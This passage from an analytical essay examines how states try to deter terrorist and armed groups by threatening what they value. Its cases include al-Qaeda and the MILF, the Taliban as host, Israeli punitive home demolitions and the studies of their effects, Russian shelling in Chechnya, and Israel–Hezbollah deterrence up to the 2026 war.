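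Washington still had good reasons to choose eradication. Hardly any American president could have offered to leave bin Laden alone after September 2001, and Davis and Jenkins hoped that crushing al-Qaeda would deter other groups later. While trying to destroy al-Qaeda, Washington could also still promise restraint to people at the edges of the network, such as a businessman who stops sending it money. A donor who expects prison for what he has already given is harder to deter, because his p0, like bin Laden's, is already close to p1, and another payment adds little to his danger.

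### Holding a cause hostage

Trager and Zagorcheva accept that a state cannot deter a highly motivated group whose aims are exactly opposed to its own. Such a group may go quiet, but only to prepare a larger attack. They place only parts of al-Qaeda in this category. When they wrote, the American government listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations, most of which cared chiefly about a local conflict, such as a fight for a separate state.

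The United States often has little stake in the local conflicts that militant groups fight, but it can change who wins them. It can arm the local government or block a group's fund-raising abroad without having to find the group's members. Trager and Zagorcheva propose that it stay out of a group's local fight as long as the group doesn't help al-Qaeda, which makes the group's own cause the hostage.

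They argue that this should work especially well on the most committed members, who would die for the cause and so don't want to endanger it even slightly. In the formula, L is so large that a small difference between p1 and p0 is enough to deter them. But this holds only if the forbidden act does little for the cause. A separatist who thinks that bombing American targets will win independence also has a large g, so his devotion makes him no easier to deter. Sheltering al-Qaeda's trainers was less central to most groups' goals, since it might bring them money or expertise but not a state.

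The threatener must also be able to withdraw whatever it offers. A state can quickly suspend aid or peace talks, but it can't easily recapture prisoners it has released.

No government can credibly threaten 42 groups at once. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, though it doesn't know how violent they will be.

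### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Their main evidence comes from the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. According to intelligence sources, the group had opened its main base, Camp Abubakar, to foreign militants at bin Laden's request. The Philippine army captured the base in July 2000, but the MILF kept fighting.

After September 2001 the Philippine government offered the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) the prospect of negotiating more autonomy, and the US Congress earmarked $30 million for the group's area. American officials threatened to put the MILF on their list of terrorist organisations, which would restrict its fund-raising abroad. The American ambassador warned that the group would lose the $30 million unless it cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah, the al-Qaeda ally that had bombed nightclubs in Bali.

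The MILF could also see what had happened to a neighbouring group, Abu Sayyaf. For about six months in 2002, some 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation against it. They killed several hundred of its members but left its leadership largely intact, and the group moved from one island to another. A similar campaign against the much larger MILF would have meant heavy losses for both sides, so each had a reason to prefer a bargain.

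In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later provided intelligence and some operational support to the army against Abu Sayyaf and a kidnapping gang that had broken away from the MILF. In December 2004 the two sides agreed on the rules for a joint group to pursue criminals in MILF territory.

Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about whether American threats advanced the peace talks, because the talks had begun before 2001. They are more confident that the threats changed the MILF's dealings with other terrorists, because the MILF had worked with them before and the new threats came at a known time.

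Even that part of the case has problems. The ambassador's warning about the $30 million dates from around October 2003, nearly a year after the MILF had promised to help with arrests, so American officials evidently thought that some links remained. Philippine officials had changed their account of these links before, apparently to suit their political needs. The MILF had also condemned the attacks of 11 September and rejected the call for a holy war against the United States. By then it probably had little to gain from helping al-Qaeda, so a modest threat could outweigh the benefit. It also had camps and territory, which made it easier to retaliate against than al-Qaeda was after 2001.

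The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014, and in 2019 its chairman became head of an interim government for a new autonomous region. In January 2015, Philippine police killed a bomb-maker linked to Jemaah Islamiah in an area where the MILF and a splinter group both had fighters. Forty-four police commandos died in the operation, some of them fighting the MILF. The group's leaders had kept to the larger bargain, but someone in the area had still sheltered the kind of militant the bargain was meant to keep out.

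### Host states as substitute hostages

An enemy can threaten the government that shelters terrorists instead of the terrorists themselves, because the government has a capital, an army and power to lose. After 11 September, Bush demanded that the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over bin Laden and close his camps. They refused, and by December American forces and their Afghan allies had driven them from power.

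The National Academies panel thought the Taliban might have tried to restrain al-Qaeda if they had believed they would lose the country. The panel saw the Taliban's defeat as a credible warning to other hosts of terrorist groups. Davis and Jenkins agreed, but expected the effect to fade unless the United States kept renewing it.

A threat to the host can restrain the group in two ways. The host may stop the group out of fear for itself, if it has enough control, or the group may hold back to protect the host, if the host matters enough to it. Suppose the Taliban valued their rule of Afghanistan at 100, while al-Qaeda valued it at only 10, because it let al-Qaeda run camps there. If an attack were worth 50 to each, the certain loss of Afghanistan would have deterred the Taliban but not al-Qaeda, which decided whether to attack.

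The Taliban's interests differed from al-Qaeda's. The 9/11 Commission reported evidence that Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, had opposed attacking the United States. A stronger threat to Omar would have helped only if he had been willing and able to overrule bin Laden.

Many host governments cannot control the groups they shelter. The panel noted that even friendly governments cannot do so completely, and Wilner expects threats against host governments to work poorly in places like Somalia, where the state doesn't control its own territory. Punishing a weak government may leave it even less able to police anyone.

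Careless threats can also raise the host's own p0. Davis and Jenkins proposed warning every state that even tolerated terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Under their proposal, the United States would lower its standard of evidence and might attack first. A lower standard makes it harder for a guilty government to escape punishment, but also makes the United States more likely to punish an innocent one. A government that expects to be blamed whatever it does has less reason to cooperate.

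Once the United States had overthrown the Taliban, it could no longer threaten to do so. In February 2020 the two signed an agreement in which the United States promised to withdraw its troops and the Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda use Afghan soil to threaten the United States. When the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, they again had a government to lose. Less than a year later, an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in the city. American officials accused the Taliban of breaking the agreement by sheltering him, but the United States did not attack their government. Al-Qaeda has not carried out a major attack on the United States from Afghanistan since the Taliban returned, although it may be too weak to do so.

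### Reputation, targeted killing and al-Qaeda's branches

Later researchers have looked for other things to threaten. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) reviews about twenty years of their work. Some study "cumulative deterrence", in which a state repeatedly defeats a group until its members expect to fail. Others study targeted killing, and Sin wants them to state clearly whether it is meant to weaken a group or to change its decisions. Killing a bomb-maker removes him, but it gives his colleagues a reason to stop only if they think stopping would keep them alive.

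Another line of work treats a group's reputation among its supporters as the thing at risk, since the group's own actions can ruin it. In a 2005 letter that American forces obtained, Zawahiri urged the head of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch to stop showing the slaughter of hostages, because ordinary Muslims would never find it acceptable. He feared losing their support, and he could keep more of it by changing the group's behaviour. His fear did not restrain the Iraqi branch, which kept up its extreme violence and later became Islamic State, al-Qaeda's rival.

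American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Al-Qaeda has not carried out another attack on American soil close to the scale of those in 2001, and its branches in Somalia, Yemen and the Sahel have mostly fought local wars. Deterrence may have contributed, but so may the deaths of al-Qaeda's leaders, tighter security and the branches' own preferences. Jemaah Islamiah's leaders announced in 2024 that they were disbanding it, after years of arrests by the Indonesian police.

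The Syrian branch, the Nusra Front, seems to support Trager and Zagorcheva's argument best. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, publicly broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, saying that he wanted to deprive the United States and Russia of a pretext for bombing. American aircraft kept striking his fighters for some time, but the break may have helped him later. In December 2024 he led the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government, and in July 2025 the United States removed his organisation from its list of terrorist groups, the same list to which it had once threatened to add the MILF.

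## Israel's demolition of attackers' family homes

Since 1967 Israel has often demolished the homes of attackers' families. No government can punish a suicide bomber after a successful attack, but almost every bomber leaves relatives behind. In *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, the Israeli economist Esteban Klor (2021) explains the hope that someone willing to die may still hold back if his children would lose their home.

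A family home is a fairly good hostage by the tests in the first section. The army knows where it is, the family can't move it, and Israel destroys nothing of its own by blowing it up. But some attackers may not care enough about the house to be deterred, and someone else may replace it. In 2005 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Israel halts razing of Palestinian attackers' homes* reported that militant groups compensated the families and helped them rebuild, which made the threatened loss smaller.

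### From a British regulation to the present

The British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations in 1945. Regulation 119 let them seize and destroy houses as punishment for illegal acts. When Israel occupied the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, it treated the regulation as part of the local law. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) reports that the army demolished almost 1,400 houses in the late 1960s, few from then until 1987, and almost 500 between 1988 and 1992, during the first Palestinian uprising. It stopped in 1998 and resumed in October 2001, a year into the second uprising, when it destroyed the house of Sa'id al-Hutri, who had killed 21 people in a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv. It demolished more than 600 other houses over the next three years.

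In these "punitive" demolitions, the army also destroyed the homes of people it accused of planning attacks, sending the attackers or helping them. If the family lived in an apartment block, soldiers sometimes filled just their flat with cement. The law requires the army to warn the family first, and most families appeal to the Supreme Court. Partly because of these steps, only about a quarter of the demolitions in the second uprising came within 30 days of the attack, according to *When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2022).

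In February 2005, during a truce, the defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, ended the practice. A military committee under General Udi Shani had reviewed it and doubted that it was legal or effective. CBS News' *Israel Vows End To House Razing* reported that the review found demolitions inflamed anger and failed to deter attacks. The newspaper Haaretz reported that the policy had worked in no more than 20 cases, counting both attackers who gave up and those whose families turned them in. The army kept the right to resume demolitions after "an extreme change in circumstances", according to a statement quoted in Dawn's *Israel stops demolition of militants homes*.

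Israel resumed demolishing attackers' family homes in 2008. In *Cost without Benefit*, a study for the Israel Democracy Institute, Cohen and Mimran (2015) attribute the decision largely to a mistaken impression that demolitions worked. They could find no data showing that demolitions deterred terrorism in the long term. The Jerusalem Post (2023) reported that nearly the whole defence establishment was convinced that they did. Officials wanted to seal the family home of a 13-year-old who had shot and wounded two Israelis. The army still uses the policy. In *IDF demolishes home of terrorist who killed two soldiers*, Baruch (2026) describes a demolition in August 2026, less than three weeks after the soldiers were shot.

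### What happened after a demolition

Benmelech and colleagues asked whether a demolition changes the number of suicide attackers from the surrounding area. They combined records of punitive demolitions from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, with Israeli security service data on all 150 Palestinian suicide attackers from October 2000 to December 2005.

| Year | Punitive demolitions | People living in the houses | Suicide attackers |
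|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (from October) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2001 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 2002 | 235 | 1,371 | 59 |
| 2003 | 218 | 1,766 | 28 |
| 2004 | 167 | 895 | 15 |
| 2005 | 2 | 17 | 13 |

The army demolished more houses where and when there were more attackers, so the two totals can rise together even if demolitions don't provoke attacks. Both peaked in 2002. The researchers therefore compared each of 16 districts with itself, month by month. They tested, for example, whether fewer attackers than usual came from Nablus in the month after the army demolished more houses than usual there. This method removes lasting differences between violent districts and quiet ones. The researchers also allowed for years that were more violent everywhere.

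Each additional punitive demolition was associated with about 6 percent fewer suicide attackers from the district in the following month. The paper's headline figure is an 11.7 percent fall for a one-standard-deviation increase in demolitions, or about two houses. For individual towns and villages, the corresponding fall was 14.9 percent.

The effect shrank towards zero over the next few months, and demolitions elsewhere in the same region had no significant effect. This is surprising if attackers weigh risks rationally, because the army applied the policy everywhere, so a man in Hebron should have learned as much from a demolition in Jenin as from one down the road. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that walking past the ruins every day may humiliate people into inaction. Rubble in a man's neighbourhood may also keep the danger in his mind for a few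 weeks, which would raise p1.

The effect was also small in absolute terms. The average district produced one suicide attacker about every seven months, and at that rate it would take around 115 demolitions, of houses with more than 700 residents in total, to prevent one attacker. The real number was probably lower, perhaps several times lower, because most demolitions took place in violent districts, where there were more attackers to deter. Suicide attackers in these years killed an average of between three and four people each.

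### Houses demolished for their location

The army also demolished houses because of where they stood, without accusing their owners of anything. It cleared a strip along Gaza's border with Egypt to stop smuggling through tunnels, and removed houses from which gunmen might fire on roads or settlements. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions "precautionary" and count 1,172 in 2004 and 2005, mostly in the border town of Rafah.

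Each additional house demolished as a precaution was followed by an increase of about 5 percent in the number of suicide attackers from that district over the next month. The paper's headline figure, a 48.7 percent rise, is for eight additional houses, while the 11.7 percent fall after punitive demolitions is for two. Per house, the two effects were about the same size in opposite directions.

Precautionary demolitions give nobody a reason to hold back, as the formula (p1 − p0) × L > g shows. Suppose a young man values his family's house at 100 and a successful attack at 20. If the army demolishes only attackers' homes, the family might have a 40 percent chance of losing the house if he attacks and a 1 percent chance if he doesn't. Attacking then adds 39 to his expected loss, which is more than the 20 he would gain, so he doesn't attack. Now suppose the house is near the Egyptian border and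 has a 50 percent chance of demolition even if he does nothing. If an attack raises that to 60 percent, it adds only 10 to his expected loss, so the threat no longer deters him, and it can't deter him at all once the house has been demolished.

But a high p0 doesn't explain why attacks increased, since it gives nobody a new reason to attack. Anger might explain the increase, by raising g. Freedman and Klor looked for anger in 25 opinion polls covering about 30,000 Palestinians. After precautionary demolitions, support for peace talks and for Fatah, the more moderate of the main parties, fell slightly, and districts where opinion hardened this way produced more attacks. After punitive demolitions, opinion mostly stayed the same, although one of their models, limited to 2004 and 2005, shows less support for talks in the following four weeks.

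Researchers call violence selective if it targets individuals for what they have done, and indiscriminate if it hits a group regardless of what its members have done. Benmelech and colleagues classify punitive demolitions as selective, although most of the people who lost their homes had not attacked anyone. The label fits in one way that matters for deterrence, since a family could expect to keep its house if none of its members took part in an attack.

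### How far to trust the findings

After a suicide attack, the army may also raid the attacker's town, kill suspects and impose a curfew, and any of these could explain a month with fewer attacks. Benmelech and colleagues controlled for curfews and killings. They also reran the analysis without the 20 cases in which the army demolished a house in direct retaliation within a month of a suicide attack. In the remaining data, demolitions had almost no correlation with Palestinian deaths, and the estimated effect of demolitions was only slightly smaller. Arrests were harder to account for because the available data did not show where they took place, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of demolishing a man's house from the effect of arresting him.

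The finding on precautionary demolitions is less certain. It covers two years with only 28 suicide attackers, and it is statistically significant only if Rafah, where the army demolished the most houses, is left out. Even without Rafah, it isn't significant at the level of towns and villages. Both findings also cover only suicide attacks, and someone who gives up a suicide bombing to save the family home might still carry out another kind of attack, such as shooting at a passing car.

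The study seems to contradict the Shani committee, but both could be right. The researchers measured the local effect of each additional demolition by comparing months and districts. This method would largely miss the effect of the policy if it frightened or enraged Palestinians everywhere at once. The suspension offers only a crude check. Punitive demolitions fell from 167 in 2004 to two in 2005, and the number of suicide attackers fell from 15 to 13. Bombers did not surge when the demolitions ended, though the truce may have prevented that. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that politics determines when such campaigns begin and end much more than counterterrorism does.

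### Random shelling in Chechnya

Russia's war in Chechnya is harder to reconcile with the view that indiscriminate violence backfires. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 artillery strikes that hit villages and towns between 2000 and 2005 and killed at least 265 people. The strikes were close to random because gunners at the Shali base followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times and places to disrupt insurgents' movements, while most of the shelling from the Khankala base was accidental or done by drunken soldiers.

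Lyall matched each shelled village with one that the Russians had not shelled but that was similar in population, poverty, terrain, recent fighting and other factors. He counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The additional fall of 0.51 attacks in the shelled villages was 24 percent of their average before the strikes. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents had not simply moved there.

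If the villagers knew that the shelling was random, it cannot have worked as deterrence by punishment, because they would have been equally likely to be shelled whether or not insurgents attacked (p1 = p0). Lyall offers two other explanations. Heavy shelling can drive away the people who feed and supply insurgents, which is closer to denial. Lighter shelling can turn villagers against insurgents whom they blame, perhaps wrongly, for drawing fire. Lyall lacked the detailed data on individual insurgents and villagers needed to test these explanations fully.

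Lyall's results show that indiscriminate violence doesn't always provoke more attacks, even in the short run. They don't overturn the Israeli results, since he studied guerrilla attacks by fighters organised in villages, over periods of three months. He calls the shelling morally abhorrent and warns against using his results to predict who will win a war.

### Punishing the family

The most serious objection to demolitions is that they punish people who did nothing. The attacker is often dead, and his wife and children must find another home. The B'Tselem researcher Shnayderman (2004) argued in *Through No Fault of Their Own* that the harm lasts for years and reaches almost every part of family life. Human rights groups have told the Supreme Court that the practice is collective punishment and a war crime. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians under occupation, forbids punishing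 people for offences they did not personally commit. Its Article 53 forbids an occupying power to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary.

Israeli officials reply that demolitions fall within the exception in Article 53 because deterring suicide attacks is a military need. They add that Regulation 119 was already law in these territories. Army leaders have argued that the deterrent effect outweighs the harm to the family's rights. The Supreme Court has almost always sided with the army and has repeatedly declined to interfere in its military judgment.

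The argument from Article 53 is strained, since a house that the army demolishes months after an attack, to influence strangers, is rarely in the way of a military operation. The argument about lives saved depends on whether the policy works. Cohen and Mimran say the policy loses its moral basis if the army cannot show that it works, but Israeli courts long denied that statistics could settle the question, though Justices Rubinstein and Hayut wrote that the state should consider re-examining the policy from time to time. Klor recalls that when the army told the Court that demolitions deterred suicide attacks, the Court answered that it had read a paper that found the evidence less clear.

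Ramsey argued that tying babies to car bumpers would be wrong however many accidents it prevented. Someone who agrees will object to demolitions even if better evidence shows that they prevent attacks. Walzer replied that people went on with their lives under the nuclear threat, but his reply does not apply to demolitions, because Israel repeatedly carries out its threat. Each demolition after an attack means that the threat failed to stop that attacker, and his family loses its home to deter future attackers.

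Recent cases have weakened the link between people's actions and the loss of their homes. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel High Court approves home demolition over thwarted West Bank rocket attack* describes a 2026 ruling that let the army demolish a suspect's apartment although the attack never took place. Justice Yael Willner reasoned that preparations for repeated rocket fire were exceptionally dangerous. The ruling may discourage people from planning attacks, but someone already planning one has less reason to stop if he expects to lose the house anyway.

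The army demolished businesses in Hebron after a deadly attack without first giving the owners a hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *State tells High Court*. The army cited urgent security risks, while the owners denied any involvement and called the demolitions collective punishment. If the owners were not involved, other shopkeepers in Hebron have learned that they can lose their property without having done anything, which raises p0 for all of them.

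## Hezbollah, an armed group that came to govern people and land

Threatening a family's home can deter one attacker at most. An organisation with voters, hospitals and a headquarters has far more to lose, so many analysts expect an armed group to become easier to deter once it governs. Al-Qaeda had almost nothing of this kind to threaten after 2001. Hezbollah, a Shiite movement that is both Lebanon's strongest militia and one of its main political parties, has many such assets, and Israel has threatened them for two decades.

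Governing also makes a group easier to find. According to a diplomatic cable in Jewish Virtual Library's *Leaked Cables on Israel*, Israel's intelligence chief, Amos Yadlin, told visiting American politicians after the Palestinian group Hamas took over Gaza that Israel now knew which office each terrorist sat in and where each one lived. He saw this as an opportunity to kill them, which is different from restraining them.

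### What Hezbollah had to lose by 2006

Iran's Revolutionary Guards sponsored Hezbollah's founding in 1982. According to the Belfer Center's *Whither Hezbollah?*, the group's first manifesto rejected the Lebanese state and called for an Islamic republic. In 1992, with Iran's approval, Hezbollah ran for parliament anyway. It joined the Lebanese cabinet for the first time in July 2005. By 2006 it had seats in parliament and on many town councils, ran businesses and large welfare programmes, and had wide support in the Shiite south, the Bekaa Valley and Beirut's southern suburbs, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hezbollah Conduct during the War*.

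A week before the 2006 war, the Israeli journalist Aluf Benn wrote that Gaza needed someone like Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader. Benn argued that Nasrallah hated Israel but had "authority and responsibility", which made him rational and fairly predictable.

Henkin (2014), in *And What If We Did Not Deter Hizbollah?*, quotes this column and explains why taking on responsibility could also lead to more attacks. After Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, many Lebanese asked why Hezbollah still needed an army. In 2004 the UN Security Council called for all Lebanese militias to disarm. Capturing Israelis to exchange for Lebanese prisoners was popular well beyond the Shiites, and it suggested that Hezbollah's weapons served the whole country. Hezbollah therefore stepped up its border operations in 2005 and 2006, as it was entering government. It now had more to lose (L in the formula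 from the first section), but also more to gain from a successful raid (g).

### The war of 2006

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah killed three Israeli soldiers on the border and captured two more. Israel responded with 34 days of bombing and a poorly executed ground invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Why they died* counts at least 1,109 Lebanese dead. Hezbollah's rockets killed 43 Israeli civilians and 12 soldiers. Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Dahiya, the part of Beirut's southern suburbs where Hezbollah had its headquarters. Human Rights Watch judged the destruction indiscriminate and disproportionate, even allowing for the fighters and weapons there.

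Two weeks after the fighting stopped in the 2006 war with Israel, Nasrallah told a Lebanese television station that none of Hezbollah's 15 decision-makers had seen "even a one-percent chance" that their raid would lead to such a war. Earlier raids had killed more Israelis without starting one. He said he would "absolutely not" have gone ahead with the raid if he had seen that chance, according to the translation in MEMRI's *Hizbullah Secretary-General Hassan Nasrallah Immediately Following 2006 Second Lebanon War* (2006).

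Taken literally, this means that Hezbollah valued what it lost at more than a hundred times what it hoped to gain, since a one percent risk would have stopped the raid. Hezbollah had just as much to lose the day before the raid, and it was just as exposed. This did not deter its leaders because, judging by Israel's past behaviour, they thought the chance of losing it was close to zero.

Henkin advises against taking Nasrallah's expression of regret literally. Nasrallah was a skilled propagandist trying to reassure an audience that included many of Hezbollah's opponents. In the same interview he claimed that Israel would have started a war by October with or without a pretext. If he believed that, the raid only brought forward a loss he already expected, and it is hard to see what he regretted. Nahmias, in *Nasrallah*, describes Nasrallah's tone as almost apologetic, but reports that he also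 reserved the right to attack Israeli soldiers who remained in Lebanon.

### The Dahiya doctrine

In October 2008 General Gadi Eisenkot, head of Israel's northern command, said that any village from which Hezbollah fired on Israel would suffer what Dahiya had suffered. He promised "disproportionate force" and called this the Dahiya doctrine. He claimed it was already working, because "the possibility of harm to the population is the main restraint on Nasrallah".

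Eisenkot later explained why he thought so in *A Changed Threat?* (2010). Hezbollah's overall goal was Shiite dominance in Lebanon, which depended on the support of the Shiite population, and the war had traumatised that population. On this account, Nasrallah needed the villagers as an elected government needs its voters, whether or not he cared about them.

Other Israelis wanted to threaten more than the villages. According to a digest in Daily Alert, Gabriel Siboni, a reserve colonel, proposed striking economic interests and centres of civilian power, and hitting more of the Lebanese state's infrastructure as Hezbollah grew closer to the government. *The Dahiya strategy*, a newspaper column by Yaron London, welcomed the idea that Arabs should answer for what their leaders did.

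Eisenkot said the villages were "not civilian villages but army bases", which would make them military targets. But he had attributed the quiet to the possible harm to the villagers, which makes the villagers hostages. Human Rights Watch had found that in 2006 Hezbollah kept most of its rockets in bunkers in empty valleys. It investigated 94 deadly incidents and found evidence of weapons in the building that Israel hit in only one. But Hezbollah fortified many villages after the war, so Eisenkot's description became more accurate over time.

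Zaki Shalom, an Israeli historian, doubted that Hezbollah would believe the threat. In *The IDF's New Response Policy vis-à-vis Hizbollah*, published that month by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, he pointed out that Eisenkot had not said whether it would take a massive barrage on cities to trigger the response or just a few rockets landing in a field. Israel had often failed to carry out such threats, and had avoided hitting Lebanese infrastructure at the start of the 2006 war. Foreign governments and many Israelis would object to killing hundreds of villagers. Hezbollah also had missiles that could reach almost anywhere in Israel.

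### Israeli cities within range

Those missiles let Hezbollah hold Israeli cities and infrastructure hostage too. In 2010 Nasrallah warned that if Israel destroyed a building in Dahiya, Hezbollah would destroy buildings in Tel Aviv. He threatened to answer an attack on Beirut's airport with one on Israel's international airport, and made similar threats about ports, refineries, factories and power plants. By 2012 he claimed to have the coordinates of specific targets.

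Szilard's list of penalties had a similar aim, but Nasrallah's was simpler because each penalty matched the offence in kind. Schelling had noticed that countries tend to retaliate in kind, so the threat was easy to understand and fairly easy to believe. Israeli threats were vaguer and grew larger over the years. In 2014 the chief of staff, Benny Gantz, spoke of setting Lebanon back 70 or 80 years, and another officer later said 300.

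The political scientist Daniel Sobelman collected these statements in *Deterrence Has Kept Hezbollah and Israel At Bay for 10 Years*, an article in The National Interest. He also found signs that Hezbollah's threats worked. The Israeli army expected the country's main airport and seaports to close on the first day of another war, and Gantz warned that such a war might begin with a precise hit on military headquarters in Tel Aviv.

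Hezbollah later used the same kind of threat to make Israel change its plans. *Hezbollah's Coercion And the Israel-Lebanon Maritime Deal* (Sobelman, 2023) describes how, between June and October 2022, the group threatened Israel's entire gas production if Israel unilaterally extracted gas from a disputed offshore field. Offshore gas platforms make good hostages because they are expensive and impossible to hide. Israel and Lebanon agreed on a maritime border that October.

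### Why the border stayed quiet

After the 2006 war, Israel and Hezbollah did not fight another for 17 years. Sobelman (2016), in *Learning to Deter*, compared their behaviour before and after that war and concluded that both had learned to practise deterrence properly. Before the war, Hezbollah kept its capabilities secret, so they could not deter Israel. Afterwards, both sides described in detail what they could destroy and why they would do it. Samaan (2014), writing for the US Army War College, similarly argued that each side protected its homeland by threatening full-scale retaliation.

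Sobelman accepted that other things also helped, including Hezbollah's losses in Syria and Iran's wish to keep its missiles in reserve. Henkin thought these might explain most of the quiet:

- **Iran.** Tehran had armed Hezbollah to discourage an Israeli attack on Iranian nuclear sites, and had no wish to use up the missiles in a border skirmish.
- **Syria.** Hezbollah had sent fighters to save Bashar al-Assad's government in the civil war there, and the Sunni extremists they faced seemed a more urgent danger than Israel.
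- **Rearmament.** Hezbollah tripled its stockpile to about 40,000 rockets and missiles within two years of the war, and would not have wanted to interrupt this.
- **Lebanese politics.** It was busy fighting its rivals at home, and by May 2008 it had won enough cabinet seats to veto government decisions. The ruins of 2006 had also persuaded many Lebanese that they needed its weapons, so it no longer needed border raids to prove it.

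Opinion polls also weaken Eisenkot's argument. About 70 percent of Lebanese Shiites thought Hezbollah had won the war, and their support for it usually stayed above 85 percent over the next four years. In October 2006, 78 percent of all Lebanese said the war would have happened whatever Hezbollah did. People who believe this have little reason to blame Hezbollah for their ruined houses, and if they don't blame it, their suffering puts little pressure on its leaders. But the polls measured reactions to one war, and Nasrallah may have feared that his supporters would be less forgiving after a second.

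None of Henkin's explanations covers the whole period. The Syrian war began in 2011, after the border had been quiet for almost five years. Rearmament explains the early years better than the later ones, when the arsenal was already enormous. Iran's interest in saving the missiles covers most of the period, but it is hard to separate from Israeli deterrence, since the missiles were worth saving only because Iran expected to need them against Israel.

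Henkin himself gives the best evidence that Israel did deter Hezbollah. Hezbollah fired hundreds of rockets and mortar shells across the border during Israel's 2002 offensive in the West Bank, but it stayed out of the Gaza wars of 2008–09 and 2014. He suggests that the timing may have been inconvenient for Hezbollah, but that would have to be true of both wars, for different reasons.

He more usefully suggests asking what Hezbollah was deterred from doing. It sent drones into Israel, planted a bomb against Israeli soldiers on the border, and in 2012 killed six people in an attack on Israeli tourists in Bulgaria. The threat to Lebanese villages seems to have helped prevent rocket barrages on Israeli towns, but it did little to stop attacks that Israel was unlikely to punish with a war.

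*The Development of Hezbollah's Deterrence Strategy Toward Israel*, published by the Israeli institute INSS two months before the quiet ended, argued that governing had made Hezbollah more careful. Lebanon's economy had collapsed, Hezbollah was the only reliable source of services for many Shiites, and its bloc had fallen from 71 parliamentary seats to 60. But its desire to be seen as Lebanon's defender encouraged it to take risks, and Iran still provided about $700 million of its official budget of roughly $1 billion. The paper noted Hezbollah's growing boldness and warned that its restraint might not last.

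### From a limited war to Nasrallah's death

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 without coordinating with Hezbollah. The next day Hezbollah began firing rockets and shells at northern Israel in what it called a "support front". Saab (2025) writes in *Why Hezbollah Fell* that it could instead have invaded northern Israel, bombarded Israeli cities with its best missiles, or offered Hamas only political support. He thinks Hezbollah chose the worst course, a limited war that provoked Israel without seriously weakening it. Iran would not accept doing nothing for Hamas, but it did not want a full war.

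For about 11 months both sides held back their heaviest attacks, so each side's threats against the other's cities probably still had some effect. Hezbollah had assumed that a weakened Israel would avoid fighting on two fronts. As in 2006, it predicted Israel's response from Israel's past behaviour, which was an even less reliable guide this time because Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people.

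In September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of booby-trapped pagers that Hezbollah had unknowingly bought from Israel, then killed Nasrallah and most of its senior commanders. CSIS's *What Is Israel Trying to Accomplish in Lebanon?* reports that Hezbollah's new leader, Naim Qassem, admitted that the group had suffered 18,000 casualties, including 5,000 deaths, by the ceasefire of 27 November.

Hezbollah became easier to infiltrate as it grew. *The 2006 Origins of Israel’s Multidomain Post-October 7 Warfare Strategy* (Celso, 2026) describes a force of more than 50,000 fighters and reservists, with barracks, payrolls and contractors that each gave Israeli intelligence a way in. An organisation like that is easier both to punish and to disarm. Much of Israel's 2024 campaign was what Schelling called brute force, since it killed commanders and destroyed rockets without waiting for Hezbollah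 to choose differently.

Celso also reports that Israeli defences intercepted about 90 percent of Hezbollah's salvos. Israel had already destroyed perhaps half of the arsenal. Together, these losses and the interceptions left Israeli cities much less exposed than Nasrallah's threats had implied, and the threats lost much of their force. This closely resembles McNamara's worry that missile defences could stop the weapons left after a first strike.

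### The war of 2026

Israel kept striking Lebanon after the ceasefire, killing 400 to 500 people over the next 15 months, and Hezbollah did not fire back. In August 2025 the Lebanese government decided to pursue Hezbollah's disarmament. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 2 March Hezbollah fired about 60 drones and rockets at Israel.

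According to *The Roaring Lion* (Mizrahi, 2026), Hezbollah's leaders knew they would suffer heavily for entering the war. Within weeks the war had displaced about a million people. The Lebanese government banned Hezbollah's military activity on the day it entered the war, but the army arrested only a few Hezbollah members, and the courts quickly released them.

The threat to Lebanon was more believable than ever because Israel had carried it out less than two years earlier. There are three main explanations for why the threat still failed.

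Hezbollah may have cared less about what it stood to lose. Many of its supporters had already lost their homes in 2024 and received no compensation, so there was less left to destroy. But it still cared about Lebanese opinion. Its first statement after Khamenei's killing presented the attack in religious terms. When many Lebanese complained that it was serving Iran, it issued a second statement the next day, citing self-defence and Israeli violations of the ceasefire.

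Hezbollah may also have expected an Israeli attack whatever it did. Lebanese leaders said they had been assured that Israel would leave Lebanon alone if Hezbollah stayed out of the war, but Hezbollah had reason to doubt this, since 15 months of restraint had not stopped the Israeli strikes. An anonymous Hezbollah source told reporters that "its turn would come" whatever happened in Iran, according to Arab News' *Hezbollah’s ‘existential’ war against Israel could be its last*. Ynet's *How Israel lost the element of surprise against Hezbollah* reports that the Israeli army had spent months preparing a surprise attack on Hezbollah's leaders and rocket launchers. If Hezbollah expected such an attack regardless, it had little reason to stay out of the war, just as a would-be attacker has little reason to hold back if the army will probably demolish his family's house anyway.

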